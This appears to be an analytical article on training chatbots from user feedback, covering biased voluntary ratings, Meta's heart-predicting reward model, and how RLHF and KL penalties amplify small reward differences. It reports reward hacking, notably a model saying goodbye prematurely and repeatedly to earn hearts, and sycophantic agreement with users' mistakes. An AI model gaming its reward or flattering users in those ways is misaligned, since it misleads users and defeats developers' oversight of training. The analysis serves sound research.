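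Other experiments suggest that this preference has limits. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a baseline assistant with an "objective" one and with two degrees of sycophancy. Satisfaction was highest for the baseline, at 4.41, and lowest for the objective assistant, at 3.76. Adding flattery did not raise satisfaction above the baseline, although the baseline may already have been fairly agreeable. People exchanged about the same number of messages with all four versions, so a company that looked only at this implicit signal would have had little reason to prefer any of them.

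In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies to personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to what the paper calls hyper-sycophantic. In most conditions, people found replies less warm once they became openly sycophantic. The exception was conflicts in personal relationships, where perceived warmth rose again at the most extreme level.

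The experiments give stronger evidence that people penalize disagreement than that they reward ever more flattery. Cheng and colleagues mostly compared replies that took the user's side with replies that didn't, and the objective assistant's low score fits the same pattern. So on most topics, ratings probably push a model toward agreeing with the user but not toward excessive flattery. Personal relationships may be an exception, and Anthropic found disempowerment potential most common in that topic.

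### Correcting for missing ratings

Statisticians have long had methods for handling missing answers, and developers of recommendation systems have adapted them to clicks and star ratings. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem in reward models. The basic method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each rating by the probability that the user would leave one. In the example of warm and plain replies, each heart for a warm reply would count 333 times and each heart for a plain one 1,000 times. With a million replies of each kind, the 1,800 hearts for warm replies and the 600 for plain ones would both give an estimate of 600,000 satisfied users, which removes the bias.

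These probabilities are hard to know. If 0.18% of users click the heart, it could be that 60% like the reply and 0.3% of those click, or that 18% like it and 1% of those click. The company can't tell which from the hearts alone, however many it collects. Suppose people who like warm replies are three times as likely to click as people who like plain ones. If the company assumed they were twice as likely, its corrected data would still favor warmth by 50%. If it assumed they were four times as likely, the data would favor plain replies by a third. Weighting also increases random error, because a single click from someone who almost never rates can count for thousands of users.

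A more robust method combines the weights with a prediction of the missing ratings:

estimate = average over all replies of [ g(x) + (o / e(x)) × (r − g(x)) ]

Here x is the conversation, g(x) is the predicted rating, e(x) is the estimated probability that the user rates, and r is the actual rating. The indicator o is 1 if the user rated and 0 if not, so an unrated reply contributes its predicted rating. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either g or e is right.

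That guarantee holds when ratings are missing at random, meaning the chance of a rating depends only on things the company can see, such as the topic or the device. It fails when the chance depends on the user's unspoken opinion. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with a kind of reply, and satisfied users rate it 0.3% of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.1%. About 82% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. The prediction g will also be 82%, because it is fitted to people who rated. The probability e will be the same for everyone, because nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two groups. The doubly robust estimate is therefore also 82%, no better than the raw share.

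To get a better estimate, a company needs information beyond the voluntary clicks, such as a survey of a random sample of users. If everyone sampled answered, 1,000 replies would give the satisfied share to within about 3 percentage points, which 100 million voluntary clicks can't guarantee. In practice, many people would dismiss the question. If half answered and 60% of those were satisfied, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. That is still narrower than the range of under 1% to over 99% that the voluntary clicks alone allow in this example.

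There is little public evidence of how well such corrections work on a live chatbot, and even a perfect one would only recover the ratings that all users would have given. In the experiments on sycophancy, everyone gave a rating, and people still preferred the answers that took their side. Reweighting also wouldn't capture regret that users feel after rating. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically. Asking users a week later might reveal many of the messages they wished they hadn't sent, but it would be slower than collecting a thumbs-up, and fewer people would answer. It would also miss users who had come to believe something false and still believed it.

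## The reward model that turns rare ratings into a score for every response

Even if the ratings are biased, a reward model trained on them lets a company act on differences between replies that are too small to detect directly. Suppose one reply to a prompt would get a heart 0.13% of the time and another 0.10%. If the company showed each reply to one user, neither would get a heart in 99.8% of cases, and the company would learn almost nothing. A reward model that has learned the difference from other conversations can rank the two replies every time, and best-of-n sampling then keeps the higher-scoring one, however small the margin. With fewer ratings to train on, the reward model ranks replies less accurately, but it can still score every reply.

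### How Meta built P[Love]

Han and colleagues chose heart reactions after comparing several signals with retention. A ten-percentage-point higher share of replies that a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user stayed. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. People who already enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, so these figures don't show that earning more hearts keeps users.

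The team then assembled 1 million examples from Meta AI's traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 100,000 of the million. Oversampling inflates the predicted probabilities but should leave their order much the same, and best-of-n sampling uses only the order. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with an output layer that produces a single number instead of the next token.

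On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] gave a loved reply a higher score than an unloved one about 85% of the time. That probably overstates its accuracy in reinforcement learning. The two replies came from different conversations, so P[Love] could do well partly by recognizing cheerful conversations, but in training it has to rank replies to the same prompt. The researchers examined this problem with a public dataset of paired replies that people had compared. A reward model trained on single replies from separate conversations was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the pairs. This result is reassuring about the format of the data, but the dataset didn't contain the biases of voluntary clicks, so the test couldn't measure their effect.

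P[Love] also predicted how whole models would perform. The team ran ten versions of its chat model on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average score and the change in its heart rate in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which would still be strong. However, none of the versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. A developer relies on the reward model most during such training, but its predictions could become less accurate then, because the training favors unusually high-scoring replies, including any that the reward model overrates.

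### What the reward model learns from hearts and from complaints

P[Love] mainly detects tone. Its highest-scoring replies were warm and empathetic, and many were farewells. Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. P[Love] also sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier hardly helped, so Meta kept the examples and relied on its separate safety reward model to counteract the bias.

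The weakness on facts may be specific to hearts, since a reward model trained on written feedback did better. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge from each WildChat user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous reply. They defined feedback much more strictly than Liu and colleagues and found it in only 18% of follow-up messages, but still obtained 186,000 training examples. On a hard benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the factual answer despite distractions of style and length, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best of the eight.

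Refusals were a problem here too, because WildChat users had complained about some that a language model judged to be correct. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels for this reason, or 0.3% of the data. When they retrained their smaller model without this correction, its accuracy at preferring a refusal when the request was harmful fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had come to disfavor refusals in general.

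A few hundred ratings can therefore have a large effect if they make up much of the evidence about one kind of reply, because the reward model applies what it learned from them to every reply of that kind.

### Five million scored responses

Meta's policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each training step used best-of-4 on 128 prompts, with a KL penalty. The run lasted about 10,000 steps, so the number of responses was roughly

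10,000 × 128 × 4 = 5.12 million

If Meta had sent all of these responses to users, about 5,000 would have received a heart. The reward models scored every response in a run that took one to two days on 256 processors.

P[Love] scored only some of the five million responses, because the helpfulness and safety reward models had their own sets of prompts. Han and colleagues don't report the split. If a quarter of the prompts went to P[Love], it scored about 1.3 million responses, or 13 for each of the 100,000 loved replies in its training data. With the same data, Meta could have made the run a tenth as long or ten times as long, sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of four, or given the scores more weight.

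### How optimization enlarges a small difference in scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what these settings do to a behavior that the reward model slightly favors. They consider an idealized policy that has fully optimized the reward against a KL penalty. Its probability for each response is proportional to

π₀(y|x) × e^(β r(x,y))

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward model's score, and β is the strength of optimization, which is greater when the KL penalty is weaker. To find how often the new policy flatters the user, one adds up these probabilities separately for flattering responses and for the rest, then divides the first total by the second. This gives

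new odds = old odds × (average of e^(βr) over flattering responses) / (average of e^(βr) over the rest)

with both averages taken over the starting model's responses. Suppose that 10% of its responses flatter the user, and that flattering responses score 0.1 points higher but are otherwise scored alike. The odds are then multiplied by e^(0.1β).

| Strength of optimization, β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering responses |
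|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 50 | 148 | 94% |

Every row uses the same reward model, trained on the same ratings. At low β, the behavior with the higher average score becomes more common. At high β, a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate the averages, so a behavior might spread even though it usually scores worse.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether stronger optimization increases or reduces sycophancy on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. As they increased optimization by raising n in best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the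 other 60% to 70%.

The balance could be worse with ratings from live users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that confirms it. Annotators usually rate responses to other people's prompts, while chatbot users nearly always rate responses to their own.

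ChatGPT's mentions of goblins show that a small difference in reward scores can visibly affect a live product, although that reward didn't come from users. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with those words. OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Meta used P[Love] on only one of its three sets of prompts, and the change in tone could have spread to the other two in the same way.

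### Three weights for the same reward

Meta's experiment comes close to directly testing how optimization strength affects a live model. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and compared them in an A/B test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
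| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in heart rate among users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | – | about half as many | about half as many |

Tripling the weight roughly tripled the gain in hearts. The measurements are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat messages as independent. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

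The average P[Love] score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, and both figures fall within the confidence intervals for the change in real hearts. There is therefore no clear sign that training exploited errors in the reward model's predictions of hearts. Users did leave more hearts, but other measures got worse.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The helpfulness reward model was trained on pairs of replies with a standard method, in which a difference of d points corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring reply. By that formula, the aggressive version's loss of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate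 version. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions, so tripling the weight made no visible difference to them.

The clearest reward hacking involved farewells. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often give hearts, like thumbs-up, at the end of a conversation. The aggressive version began saying goodbye in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times, it responded with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues report no such repetition in the moderate version and say that testing different weights was an effective way to limit the problem.

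A lower weight removed the repetition but left much of the change. About 60% of the rise in "bye" had already occurred at a weight of 0.1, and follow-up questions had fallen by about half. In one comparison of the moderate version with the baseline, a user said hello, and the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting. Someone who looked only for obviously broken conversations would have missed most of this shift.

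The farewells also explain little of the gain in hearts. In a million replies, the aggressive version said "bye" about 20,800 more times than the baseline and collected about 280 more hearts. If replies with the extra farewells received hearts at the usual rate for farewells, 0.2% instead of 0.1%, they would account for about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone. The researchers confirmed the change in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading examples.

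The increase in goodbyes was mild for a case of edge instantiation. After 10,000 training steps, "bye" was 3.9 times as common in the aggressive version, just under the fourfold increase that a single round of best-of-4 can produce. The average hides the conversations where the model said goodbye at every turn, since the repetition was most common when the prompt was unclear. Meta had also prevented the familiar hack of exploiting length by checking beforehand that P[Love] scores had little correlation with it, and reply length changed by no more than 2%.

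The experiment used only three weights, with one training run at each, so it can't show the weight at which the effect starts to speed up or level off. A weight of 1 or 3 might have produced a model that says little except goodbye, or the helpfulness reward and the KL penalty might have prevented that. Han and colleagues suggest a safer design for future work, in which P[Love] counts only when the helpfulness score is high. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

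### Chai's earlier experiments

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) appeared two years before Meta's paper. It describes how Chai Research, a much smaller company whose app lets people talk to AI characters, trained reward models to predict implicit feedback, such as whether the user kept chatting or asked for a different reply. The data came from 50 million partial conversations, and nobody had to label them by hand.

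Chai used these scores to choose among replies, not to retrain its chatbot. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and Chai sent the one that a reward model about one fiftieth its size scored highest. This best-of-4 sampling shifts the distribution of replies by at most 0.64 nats of KL divergence. It was enough to lengthen conversations by up to 70% and, in a separate test on new users, to increase the number still active on day 30 by 30.3%. The original chatbot was weak by later standards, which left plenty of room for improvement.

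The choice of signal mattered as much as the amount of selection. A reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue made conversations 23.6% longer but raised day-30 retention by only 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another made conversations 3.6% longer and raised retention by 24.7%. Predicting both gave the 30.3% gain in retention. A company that chose its reward model by conversation length would have picked the worst of the three for retention.

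Chai's results also qualify the claim that sparse data doesn't limit pressure. Between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, with the number of candidate replies fixed at four. Making the reward model ten times larger added about 5 points. With more data, the reward model picked the engaging reply more often, so the same amount of selection had a larger effect.

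Raising the number of candidates from four to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, though the paper leaves the margin of error for that figure blank. Chai stayed with four because each extra candidate takes more computing power and can slow the reply, and an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. A developer that trains the preference into the model, as Meta did, does the selection once rather than for every reply, so it can do much more of it.

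All of Chai's measures came from what users did or how they rated replies, so they couldn't show a harm like the drop in helpfulness that Meta measured with its second reward model.

### Other live systems

Meta has used the same approach for advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on the share of viewers who clicked on each ad. It used versions of ads that differed only in their text, each seen by thousands of people, so the picture and the target audience couldn't explain the difference in clicks. This avoids much of the problem with hearts, which can reflect the context as well as the reply. Most of the clicks predate the ad-writing model and were on text written by human advertisers, so they aren't strictly deployment feedback, but the reward model has the same role.

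The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against these scores with a KL penalty. They also penalized length, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long ads. In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model trained only to imitate good examples.

A company with enough traffic can do without the reward model. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training a deployed video recommender, one using a reward model's scores and the other using users' own reactions. Training on the reward model's scores increased watch time by 0.54%, and training on direct feedback increased it by 0.61%. The report describes the reward model as susceptible to reward hacking, which direct feedback reduces. Direct feedback is easier to use for a recommender than for a chatbot, because watch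 time provides a signal for every video, while few chatbot replies get a heart.

In one case from Meta's work on AI characters, optimization went far enough to defeat its own purpose. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of replies, some of them to real users' conversations. Nie and colleagues report that the reward model for user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had typically won 50% to 65%. A second reward model, for conversations on Meta's internal test platform, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, after rising by 18.2% with the version before. Users didn't respond as the scores predicted, unlike in the heart experiment, where hearts did increase but helpfulness fell.

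Emoji use also spiked around that version. A separate experiment showed that the reward model isn't always the cause. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the model couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Some of the change during reinforcement learning may therefore come from the policy amplifying its own tendencies, which a better reward model alone wouldn't stop.

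After the twelfth version, Meta decided that a new version should win no more than 65% of comparisons, and ideally about 60%, as scored by the reward model. Best-of-2 sampling wins up to two thirds of the time against a single, separately sampled response, so by this measure the limit allows each release slightly less optimization than one round of best-of-2. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The team had also changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis, so the limit may not fully explain the rise.

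## What the KL penalty holds back and what it lets through

A KL penalty acts during training, unlike Meta's 65% limit, which applies to versions that have finished training. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty's reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The penalty's weight determines how much it restrains the policy, and some published weights restrain it very little.

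### The objective and its solution

With the penalty, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. A higher β here means weaker optimization, whereas Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse. Written with this β, their idealized policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no policy does better, one can solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes

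β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π\* is also the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses to some prompt flatter the user and score 3β higher than the others, which all score the same. The odds of flattery start at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by e³, or about 20, gives 20 to 99, so flattery rises to about 17% of responses. The KL divergence is 0.33 nats, roughly half of what best-of-4 sampling can produce.

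| Reward advantage | Behavior that starts at 1% | Behavior that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 3β | 17% | 20 in a million |
| 7β | 92% | 0.11% |
| 14β | 99.99% | 55% |

The KL penalty protects more strongly against behaviors that are rarer in the reference model, but this protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. A behavior that starts at 1% needs an advantage of 4.6β to reach half of all responses. One that is 10,000 times rarer needs 13.8β, only three times as much. The penalty rules out a response completely only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, and language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

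### When optimization increases sycophancy

The penalty treats all movement away from the reference model alike, so the reward determines whether the policy becomes more or less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is strong, the share of responses showing a behavior changes by roughly p(1−p) × gap/β, where p is the original share, the gap is the average reward of responses with the behavior minus that of responses without it, and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, weak optimization will therefore change that rate very little.

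They also trace the reward gap back to the people who compared the responses. If the standard statistical model fits those people's choices, the gap depends on the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. That average can favor corrections even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, because the mistake is glaring. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so their average is slightly below zero. The reward model would then score corrections a little higher on average, even though raters preferred agreement in 54% of comparisons.

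Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts just enough from the reward of agreeing responses to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. In the example of flattery at 1%, the correction would be 3β. The corrected policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected π\* of all policies under which such agreement doesn't rise, so it keeps as much as possible of what training achieved. OpenAI applied a similar idea when it used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT‑5.

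The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, and the researchers didn't train a model with their correction. A developer would also need to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when users only imply what they believe. A policy trained against an unreliable detector could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

### Small averages and large local changes

The KL divergence averaged over all prompts can stay small even when the model's behavior changes greatly on a few of them. Suppose the reference model gives a certain harmful response to one kind of prompt once in 1,100 times. If the trained model always gives that response, the KL divergence on those prompts is ln 1,100, or about 7 nats. If those prompts make up 0.1% of traffic and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.007 nats, about a hundredth of what best-of-4 sampling can produce.

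The penalty is no weaker on these prompts, however. They contribute 0.1% of both the average reward and the average penalty, so their rarity cancels out. The outcome depends on the reward gap between the harmful response and the alternatives on these prompts. A gap of 7β raises the harmful response's probability from one in 1,100 to 50%, and a gap of 10β raises it to 95%. If the reward model scores the harmful response no higher than the alternatives, its probability does not rise.

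Rare prompts get some further protection because training is finite. A run the size of Meta's, with 1.28 million prompts and four responses to each, would include about 1,280 of these prompts. At the original rate, the harmful response would appear fewer than five times in the 5,120 responses to them. The policy might therefore never learn to give that response from these prompts, though it could still learn to from similar ones.

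Averaging can hide changes within a reply too. The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens and the first is "Yes" or "No". Raising the probability of "Yes" from 1% to 17%, with the rest of the model's behavior unchanged, adds about a third of a nat to the whole response, or less than 0.001 nats per token, although it may reverse the advice.

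Training systems usually estimate the divergence from sampled responses. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the log of the probability ratio can be very large for rare samples, which makes the estimates noisy and can destabilize training. Developers can limit the noise by clipping the log-ratio at a maximum, but the penalty then understates the largest changes. With a maximum of 5, for example, the response that should receive a penalty of 7 nats would receive only 5.

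The penalty also does little to stop a policy from dropping behaviors of the reference model. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this form of KL divergence penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the absence of responses the reference model would have given. If 20% of the reference model's replies ask a follow-up question, removing all of them adds only 0.22 nats to the divergence. This may partly explain why follow-up questions fell by half in Meta's experiment with hearts despite the KL penalty.

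### Over-optimization

A policy can move toward a higher reward-model score without getting better. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They used its judgments of 90,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, optimized GPT‑3 models against those, and scored the results with the original. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the true score followed

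best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall. The formulas imply that best-of-n sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

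Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep favoring length even where it no longer helps. Ordinary random error in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If the errors are independent of quality, normally distributed and as variable as quality itself, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, so further optimization still helps.

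"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, in its experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the true score a policy achieved at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. The paper warns that this finding might be sensitive to the settings used.

Later studies extended these results to other methods and to different amounts of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, so a company can't avoid over-optimization simply by dropping the reward model. Discouraging long answers didn't solve the problem either, and may have made it worse.

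Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

Here K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons support about 7.6 nats of optimization and a gain of at most 3.9σ. With 10 million comparisons, the figures are 12.2 nats and 4.9σ. A hundred times as much data supports about 4.6 more nats and raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

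The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score grew roughly as predicted, even when noise changed a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted some of the results equally well. The simulated rater did not select which responses to rate, so the rule covers errors from scarce or noisy data but not bias.

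### Reward models that make enormous errors

KL penalties can fail completely if a reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme scores are errors, these policies may be no better than the reference model.

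The proof constructs a policy that copies the reference model most of the time but produces a response scoring above t with probability c/t. These responses add at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. Whether their KL penalty shrinks as t grows depends on the tail of the reference model's reward distribution. The table sets c at 10 and compares a heavy tail, in which the reference model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, with a normal distribution.

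| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | about 5,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | about 5 million nats |

When the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, the trained policy can keep the same gain in reward while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks toward zero. The normalizing constant Z(x) is infinite for every penalty weight β, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

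The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. In the first row, the reference model would produce a suitable response once in a billion tries, while Meta's whole run sampled about five million responses. Training would probably have to reach such a policy gradually, through responses with steadily higher scores.

Evidence so far suggests that reward models' scores don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, including the 7-billion-parameter Starling, on random text and on chatbot replies. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling scored too highly. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts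 of the length they searched, so a stronger search might find worse errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and some of its experiments required artificially created heavy tails.

Light tails aren't enough to make optimization safe, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing the penalty keeps improving true quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores could then go to mediocre responses that it overrates. They suggest that some dependence between error and quality explains why the curves found by Gao and colleagues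 turn down.

Developers can also prevent heavy tails by limiting the reward. P[Love] predicts a probability, which can't exceed 1. If training uses that probability directly as the reward, no response can be more than e^(1/β) times as likely under π\* as under the reference model. This limit is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but when β is 0.001 it is too large to matter in practice.

Another option is to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their analysis, best-of-n sampling also avoids runaway rewards, because the expected score grows only with a power of ln n.

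### Unfamiliar prompts

A KL penalty can also fail because of its reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that has learned to imitate trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives one such action a probability of 1%, its KL divergence from the people's behavior is only 0.01 nats. A policy can then raise that probability to 17% with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the reference model.

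The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that favors simple explanations. After any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward within a limited KL budget, whose size depends mainly on how briefly the event and the goal can be described. More examples of human behavior help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

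Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show this failure in full. When they trained a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral, an open model, they found that it exploited the probability Mixtral still gives to simple behaviors. The result was bad but not catastrophic. The repeated farewells that Meta's model gave in response to gibberish look similar, since they were a very simple reply to an unusual prompt, but they don't test the theorem.

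### Training with little or no penalty

Some recent training recipes, such as DAPO, leave out the KL penalty. *ARMOR* uses DAPO as its baseline. When the researchers resumed training from the best version so far, its performance on validation problems began to fall immediately. With a KL penalty, performance stagnated. Gao and colleagues also set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments. Their training algorithm, PPO, still limited how far each update could move the policy from a recent version of itself. This slowed the drift from the starting model but did not limit the total drift.

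*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure, which it calls reference drift. The reward rises steadily, so the run looks successful, but the KL divergence keeps climbing and scores on a separate test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. *What Broke & Why* recommends a β of at least 0.001. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001.

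With a β of 0.001 and a reward that runs from 0 to 1, an advantage of 0.003 is enough to raise a behavior's rate from 1% to 17%. Recipes scale their rewards differently, so the same β can be stricter in one than in another. But some of Wolf and colleagues' policies moved more than 200 nats from the starting model in a single round. At settings like theirs, the length of the run probably limits the policy more than the penalty does.

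It isn't clear how many companies train on user feedback without a KL penalty. Meta used one in its work on both hearts and ad clicks. DAPO comes from work on problems with checkable answers, so its popularity there is weak evidence about chatbots trained on ratings.

### Small steps that add up

The penalty limits the policy's distance from the reference model, so its effect depends on whether that model stays fixed. *ARMOR* resets the reference to the best version so far and says this matches practice in long training runs. *What Broke & Why* advises keeping the original reference in most cases, because replacing it weakens the policy's tie to the original model's abilities.

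If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the reward stays the same, k rounds at weight β multiply each response's original probability by e^(kr/β), which has the same effect as one round at weight β/k. The table continues the example of flattery that starts at 1% and scores 3β higher.

| Round | Share of flattery | KL divergence from the previous version | KL divergence from the original |
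|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 2 | 80% | 0.97 nats | 3.2 nats |
| 3 | 99% | 0.17 nats | 4.5 nats |

Each of the three rounds moves the policy by less than 1 nat, and together they sum to 1.5 nats, but the final policy is 4.5 nats from the original. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would see the smallest change in the third round, when flattery becomes nearly universal.

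Companies can also collect new ratings and retrain the reward model between rounds, which should correct some of its errors. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that d, the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds with fresh data then raises the final true score by b × d × ln k. But under the same assumption, four rounds of 5 nats each end 80 nats from the start, because quadrupling d multiplies the KL divergence by sixteen.

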